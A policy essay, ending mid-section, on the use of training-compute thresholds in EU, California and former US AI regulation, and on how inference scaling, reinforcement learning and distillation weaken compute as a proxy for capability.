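# Metrics beyond training compute for regulating AI systems

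## What a regulatory trigger does and how training compute became one

Several governments apply stricter rules to the most capable AI models, so they need a way to identify them. A trigger is the condition that brings a model or its developer under a legal duty. In the European Union and California, the main trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Extra duties begin above a threshold, which is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) for the EU's most heavily regulated class of model and 10^26 in California.

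Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI training mostly uses. FLOP measures a quantity of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse in print, and in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) advises lawmakers to keep them apart.

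Developers of language models have usually spent most of these operations on pre-training, the first large phase of training. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Post-training covers later phases that refine the model, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. Running the finished model is called inference, and the operations used to answer users' requests are inference compute, which is separate from training compute.

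Regulators are concerned with what a model can do and how much harm could follow. Training compute is a measurable proxy for both.

### Why regulators start with a cheap filter

Finding out directly whether a model is dangerous takes skilled people, access to the model and time. The EU AI Act puts much of that work on the provider, its term for whoever develops a model and places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Someone must then check this work, and Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before the Commission's enforcement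 powers began in August 2026.

Thirty-six people cannot examine every text and image generator on sale in Europe. They may struggle even with the models above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

Timing is another reason to filter on something simpler than a safety test, because some precautions have to be in place during training. Heim gives the example of cybersecurity. If a model is worth stealing, its developer needs to guard it before it is finished and can be tested. A regulator therefore wants a number that is easy to obtain and available early, even if it is rough.

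### The case for training compute as the filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, credits training compute with four useful properties: it tracks capability, developers know it before deployment, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks cost. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The case for using training compute as a trigger rests mostly on its link to capability. That link is based on scaling laws, the statistical regularities by which a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more training compute. Erben and colleagues point to data from the research institute Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which the larger training runs had lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. But loss doesn't directly measure anything regulators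 worry about. Compute correlates less strongly with average performance across many tasks, though still well enough to forecast benchmark results, and Erben and colleagues call it an unreliable predictor of performance on any individual task. Yet regulators usually worry about individual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called compute thresholds shortsighted, partly because the link between compute and risk is so uncertain.

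The historical trend also gives the claim some support. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and language models became more capable over the same period. But algorithms and data also improved, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the gain came from compute.

Heim adds that a rule based on training compute is harder to evade than one based on a benchmark score. A company could hold down its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but with a given architecture and algorithm, a smaller training run produces a weaker model. As methods improve, however, later developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, even if they aren't trying to evade the rule.

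The claim that developers know the figure early is easier to accept, because a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months and companies plan spending on that scale in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing a threshold about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They infer this from how companies plan large expenses, since the companies publish little about their schedules. At that point the regulator learns that a large model is coming, but almost nothing about what it will be able to do.

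Outside verification of training compute is still mostly a possibility. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the model or its data, which is why Heim thinks compute is easier to verify than capability. But Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive verification to remain infeasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. In November 2026 an open letter to EU leaders complained that the Act's most demanding obligations still rest on providers' own declarations. The letter, which Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those on compute.

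The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of operations. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the chips run at 40% of their peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $12.5 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million. These figures leave out salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Because of these costs, a threshold this high excludes university groups and most start-ups, at least for now, but the price of a given amount of compute keeps falling.

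### Two ways of counting

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from the use of hardware. The design method needs the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 reflects what happens to each token during training. The model first processes the token in a forward pass, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes two operations plus four, for every parameter and every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and went through 15.6 trillion tokens, so

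C ≈ 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

or nearly four times the EU threshold.

The formula ignores most of the computation used for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in a text. That computation increases with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues tested how much this matters for Llama 3.1. About 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used texts of about 8,000. Including attention in full gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula gives. Using the wrong value for P would cause a larger error. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P has to be the number of parameters used per token.

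The hardware method multiplies the number of chips N, their peak speed H in FLOP/s, the share of that peak they achieve in practice U, and the running time L in seconds:

C = N × H × U × L

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. Multiplying that time by a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission prints 6.5). The formula also works as a sanity check. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need a little over two months to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models.

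Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty here. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations, so training runs for language models typically reach between 20% and 60% of peak speed. A developer can read the figure from its own logs, but an outsider who has to guess it could be wrong by a factor of three.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree when decent information is available, and differ by a factor of two at most, even where the person calculating had to guess some inputs. At recent growth rates, a factor of two is about six months of growth in frontier training compute. A difference that size can determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it, but doesn't matter for a model at ten times the threshold.

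Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets providers use any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission also wants all operations to count equally, whatever their numerical precision, which stops developers from discounting the lower-precision arithmetic that much modern training uses.

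Neither formula specifies which computations to count. Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Providers should make their first estimate of training compute before the large pre-training run starts, because that is when they allocate the chips. If the estimate is below the threshold, they still have to keep a running total during training and for as long as the model is in use, since any later fine-tuning they do adds to the count.

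### The thresholds in law

The United States used the method first. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they were developing or planning to develop a model above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but one appeared to have reached the biological one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

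California law now uses its main figure. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, though some duties apply only to companies above a revenue limit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and New York was considering its own law, the RAISE Act, at the time.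 Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

California's legislators knew that the threshold would miss some risks. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

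The EU uses training compute at two levels. The lower one helps determine whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines such models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform many distinct tasks, so a small company may struggle to tell whether its model qualifies. The Commission's guidelines therefore add an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission derived the number from eight real models of around a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Because training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens does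 not.

A model's capabilities can override the compute criterion in either direction. A speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is outside the definition if transcription is all it does well, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is inside it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Compute also sets a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, which take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

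The higher level, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself and identifies general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties.

| Instrument | Threshold | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 | Source for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus output in language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025; the criterion is indicative | European Commission |
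| EU guidelines, modified model | More than one third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the modification | As above | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
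| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Signed September 2025 | Orrick |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data | Notice to the government, sharing of safety test results | Revoked January 2025 | Heim |

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, chiefly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it.

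### How the EU presumption works

Under Article 51, the legal test for the systemic-risk class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them. The provider can try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof.

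Under Article 52, a provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice contains the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. The provider may also argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. To support this argument, the European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the class, because the risk still exists if the provider has to keep it under control.

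The provider's duties continue after it files these arguments. If the Commission rejects them, all the obligations have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the obligations end when the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission says "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as the field advances. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it. Over time, more of the models above the threshold will be ordinary ones with a reasonable case for exemption, and Commission staff will have to review each case. They will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 can expect to have an easier time getting an exemption than one at 5 × 10^26.

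Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and Annex XIII lists the criteria. The duties then start when the provider learns of the decision, and after six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it gives new and detailed reasons. If a provider crosses the 10^25 threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators as technology develops, and requires it to do so when necessary.

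### Heim's argument for a first filter only

Heim's defence of compute thresholds, which he developed further with Leonie Koessler later in 2024, gives them a smaller role than some laws do. He argues that training compute should trigger further evaluation and scrutiny, but should not be the only basis for deciding which rules apply to a model. Governments would then know that a very large model exists or is on its way, and could act if evaluation finds a serious risk to society. Many other harms from AI, such as those in hiring or lending, depend on how people use a model, and Heim would leave those to sector-specific rules.

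He also argues that compute, though an imperfect measure, works better as a first step than the alternatives. Benchmarks go out of date and can be manipulated. The quality of training data has too many dimensions to reduce to a single number. Compute is a single number that the developer has before training starts, and a company can't lower it without giving up performance.

This argument is a convincing answer to complaints about false alarms. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer files a notice and an evaluation can clear it. Misses are a harder problem, because nobody evaluates a model that stays below the threshold. The EU can designate such models, but someone has to notice them first by some means other than training compute. The argument therefore depends on dangerous models below the threshold being rare.

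The laws also rely more heavily on the compute count than Heim does. In the EU, obligations begin when a model reaches the threshold, before anyone outside the company has evaluated it. In California, the count is part of the definition of a frontier model. As the duties that depend directly on the count get heavier, its accuracy matters more, and calling it only a first step is less reassuring.

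In April 2024, Heim could reasonably assume that few dangerous models would fall below the compute threshold, since less training compute generally meant a weaker model. A year later, Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best available proxy before deployment, but they reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. One cause they named was a new kind of model, beginning with OpenAI's o1, that gains ability from the computation it performs while answering.

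## How inference-time compute separates capability from training compute

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's scores on a hard mathematics test rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute the finished model used on each question. Using more compute on each question is called inference scaling. A model's training compute stays the same however long the model works on a task, so the same model, with the same legal status, can be far more capable for a user who pays for a long run than for a user who wants an answer in two seconds.

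### How a finished model turns computation into better answers

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it generates, so longer answers take more compute. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, or 8 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer, not counting attention.

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to have the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can build on partial results it has written down. In a long chain, it can also find a mistake and start again from an earlier step. Older models did a little of this when users asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models such as o1 were given extra training to do it at length.

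Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared o1, at its high setting, with GPT-4o, which they believe is its base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. They guess that the extra training that produced o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, which would barely change the model's position relative to a legal compute threshold. Since o1 had both the extra training and longer reasoning, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

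A model can also attempt the same question many times. If it has a 1% chance of solving a programming problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 tries, it is above 99%. But the user still has to find the correct program among the failures. If the problem comes with automatic tests, they can identify it. Otherwise, the user can take the most common answer (majority voting) or have another model score the answers and keep the best (best-of-N). Majority voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples then only make that answer look more certain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls repeated sampling "parallel scaling" and longer reasoning "sequential scaling".

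In search, a program has the model propose several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and spends further compute on the best of them. This greatly improved the play of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

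Agents use inference compute in a loop. A program passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a system that runs code, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. Each round uses more tokens but brings in information the model couldn't get by reasoning alone, such as whether a piece of code crashed. The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind cite Anthropic's Claude Code, which works this way, as a product whose design makes it far better at programming than the bare model, without additional training compute.

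### Which tasks gain, and where the gains level off

Ord expects inference scaling to help most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning, and tasks that take people a long time. Longer reasoning is unlikely to produce an obscure fact that the model did not learn in training, though a search tool might.

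Even on suitable tasks, accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out to explain. If going from one million to ten million tokens adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take another 90 million tokens. Eventually accuracy stops rising, because repeated sampling can't find a solution that the model has almost no chance of producing, and models have trouble using very long texts, including their own reasoning.

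Cybersecurity is a good place to study these effects because many of its tests have a clear result, such as whether the model gets into a system. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular. On AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises, success rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed per task. Models needed a budget of at least ten million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of those. The newest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

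When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks in April 2026, its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. A month later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest narrow exercises within 2.5 million tokens, whereas earlier models had needed a large budget to show what they could do on such exercises. Extra inference also doesn't help equally with all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared models at fixed levels of spending and found that more inference improved performance on attack exercises, while defensive investigations followed a different pattern.

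### The exchange rate

If inference compute can replace training compute, a regulator needs to know at what rate. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated this before reasoning models existed, and their estimates varied by task. For most language tasks, they thought a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. For tasks that break down into steps, 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute could allow a cut by a factor of 100. Where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, 100,000 to a million times the inference compute could allow a cut by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

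The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute can also change as a system improves. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex, varying their training and the amount of search they did during play. For weak programs, about 40 times more search replaced a tenfold increase in training, while for strong ones, about 13 times more search replaced a fortyfold increase. Near perfect play, more search could no longer replace training.

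According to Ord, at current margins, 10 times the inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. He bases this range on Villalobos and Atkinson. An earlier version of his essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), also draws on previous board-game research. The range is therefore an interpretation of older evidence, and nobody had measured it on reasoning models. As a rule of thumb, the earlier version also counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training.

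*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute need to reach the same benchmark score. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has a direct interest in whether inference can get around such a limit. He combined published benchmark runs with estimates of the models' training compute, and averaged the ten best scores in each range of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14,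 or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Both figures fall within Ord's range, but both are very uncertain. Most developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, so many of the inputs are estimates. Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because each token takes fewer operations on a smaller model. The less heavily trained models probably needed less than 14 times as much inference when measured in FLOP.

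These rates can be applied to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Its user runs it at 100 times the usual inference, which is two tenfold steps. At the low end of Ord's range each step is worth a factor of 3, so

10^24 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

just under the EU line. At the high end each step is worth a factor of 10, so

10^24 × 10 × 10 = 10^26 FLOP,

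ten times the EU line and level with California's threshold. The other estimates fall between these two results.

| Rate | What 100 times the inference is worth in training | Model that would perform equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, low end | 9 times | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ord, rule of thumb | 25 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the quoted token counts | 53 times | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
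| Ord, high end | 100 times | 10^26 FLOP |

This assumes that the rate holds over both steps, which is plausible for tasks whose solutions a computer can check but doubtful for many others. Ord gives a larger example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the inference might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. His rule of thumb gives roughly that result, but performance on the task would have to keep improving with extra inference over four tenfold steps. For easily checked tasks, the largest tradeoff that Villalobos and Atkinson measured was a millionfold increase in inference in place of a thousandfold increase in training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times the inference is worth only 100 times the training compute, so the model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

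### One model at two budgets: FrontierMath Erdős

The exchange rates above compare different models. A set of mathematical experiments from September 2026 comes close to holding the model fixed while changing the spending. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The systems had software tools and an offline collection of mathematics papers, but no human help or internet access. Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

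A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts, including the original run, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
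| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Together, the attempts produced two and a half times the results for eleven times the money, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of spending, because Adamczewski and Bloom also varied the agent's set-up and tried some conjectures more often than others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns twice that the wider total is not a benchmark score. For most conjectures the extra spending yielded no proof, with 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved ones all failing.

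A pricing error in the original run allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the true prices, which removed the $405 disproof of conjecture 1. With the same training compute, the same set-up and one attempt per conjecture, Astra therefore resolved two conjectures within $300 and three within about $550. The difference is only one conjecture, and Astra might have worked differently if it had been given its true budget.

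People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page. Many of the solutions appeared together in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Better models, more inference or both could explain these solutions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of inference alone.

### Compute per task and total compute served

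The compute spent on a task is what improves the answer. A developer's total inference compute adds up every task for every user, so it can be huge even if the model uses little compute on each one. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^19 operations on a task of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's network tests. That is about two millionths of the compute Meta used to train Llama. A billion ordinary answers of a thousand tokens each would use 10,000 times as much compute as the long task, but the larger total wouldn't improve any of those answers.

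Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* has a similar example. A developer that raises its inference compute from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP can run twice as many copies of a model and get twice the output, but each copy is only as capable as before. With a fixed number of chips, the developer has to choose between more copies and longer runs. Ord points out that using 100 times the compute per task leaves enough for only 1% as many tasks.

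Companies that serve many customers have a reason to keep each answer cheap. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected the widely available version of a model to use little inference compute, while the company itself or a few customers used a more capable version that required more. OpenAI later began charging ten times as much for access to its highest-inference models. A regulator could not detect this difference between versions by measuring the total compute used to serve a model, though the total would give some idea of how widely people use it.

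### Does this defeat the thresholds?

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and capability, on which compute thresholds depend, because a model below a threshold may now perform like one above it. He is particularly concerned about someone who uses perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a handful of important tasks. A person looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers. If more inference can improve those answers, more models become good enough to provide that help.

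How far this applies to weapons is uncertain, since a computer can't check a design for a pathogen the way it checks a proof, and laboratory tests are slow. The argument fits software attacks better, because an attacker can often find out within seconds whether an exploit works, and failed attempts against a private copy of the target have few consequences. The results from AISI also suggest that a model below the line could gain a lot in cybersecurity.

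High cost and scarce chips limit how many people can use 100 times the normal inference, which is a reasonable answer to fears about mass use. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. That capacity is growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity. Scarcity does much less to limit someone with only a few tasks, since even the most expensive of the successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost only $1,384.

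The cost barrier may not last long either. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a result that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in about 13 months. The estimate is shaky because other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of the fall also comes from better models, not from cheaper use of the same one.

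A stronger reply is that the gains from additional tokens level off. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget, so a smaller model usually stopped improving before it caught the leaders. He compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a small model may struggle to catch up on the difficult tasks that worry regulators.

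But on most of the benchmarks he studied, the number of tokens at which scores peaked rose over time. Ord similarly observes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and still improve. The benchmark data also leave out repeated sampling with a filter, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest tradeoff between training and inference compute.

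How much inference scaling weakens a training-compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to find the most capable models, the effect is limited, because heavily trained models can use extra inference too and will probably stay ahead. The EU's legal test is of this kind, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones available. Ord concludes that governments need not abandon compute thresholds, though he wrote in an earlier version of his essay that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. But if the purpose is to catch every model that can, for example, break into a company's network, a fixed training-compute threshold will miss more of them as inference gets cheaper and developers learn to use more of it.

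Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models may reach advanced capabilities through inference, but argue that this happens downstream, after the developer has finished its work, and so lies outside a threshold aimed at developers. Ord sees a similar difficulty with adding inference compute to the total, because the total would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The argument that inference happens downstream works well when a developer releases a model for others to run on their own machines, but it is less convincing when the developer runs the model itself, decides how long it may reason and sells the longest runs at a higher price.

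Erben and colleagues would still count inference toward training compute when a developer builds it into the training process, for example by having a model work through many attempts and then training on the results.

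## How reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation complicate the count

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. A regulator could estimate the compute for that one run and ignore the rest. Developers now also use compute to have models practise problems, write training text and teach smaller models. The essay gives three reasons why the total number of operations has become a poorer guide to capability. An operation in one phase of training can add much more ability than one in another, some of the compute that shapes a model falls outside the phases that laws count, and a finished model can do more when it has tools and time to reason.

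### Learning from a model's own attempts

When reinforcement learning is used to train a model to reason, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and each attempt is scored. Generating these attempts is inference, so a rule that counted only the compute used to update the model's parameters would leave out much of the compute used in training.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so writing the answers takes 200 operations for every 60 used in training. Counting only the training would miss 77% of the computation. The gap can be far larger when a model searches before it answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move by search and only 10^11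 to learn from it.

Erben and colleagues would count both parts. Under their test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating AlphaGo Zero's practice moves counts because the moves suited one version of the program and would have been much less useful for training another. The European Commission similarly requires providers to count discarded samples as well as the ones they keep toward its systemic-risk threshold, so all 100 answers in the example above would count.

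Even a complete count of training compute treats every operation alike, although operations differ widely in their effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model. At the start, the model solved 10% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. After 8,000 training steps it solved 71%, and Epoch AI estimates that those steps used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. For the related model R1, Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of total compute, but they warn that a single example may not be representative. AIME is also particularly well suited to reinforcement learning because its answers are whole numbers that a program can check. More traditional post-training used much less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1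 405B, in which the model learns from selected examples, took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has been rising. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, though it published no operation counts. Tenfold growth every few months can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training run, because it can then grow only as fast as the total. A large share is also easier for a threshold to handle, since a developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training doubles its count. R1-Zero is a harder case because reinforcement learning raised its count by only a fifth.

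Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute. Reinforcement learning that uses one-fifth as much compute as pre-training accounts for about 17% of the two combined, so R1-Zero's training could fall within this exemption. Erben and colleagues based the cut-off on the error margin of compute estimates, not on how much a technique improves a model. Regulators could still ask for details where they saw a risk, but they would need to know which techniques to ask about.

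### Synthetic data, distillation and reward models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's text or from its logits, the teacher's scores for every possible next token. Logits contain more information because they show which other tokens the teacher scored highly. Either way, the student needs less training of its own because it benefits from the teacher's training.

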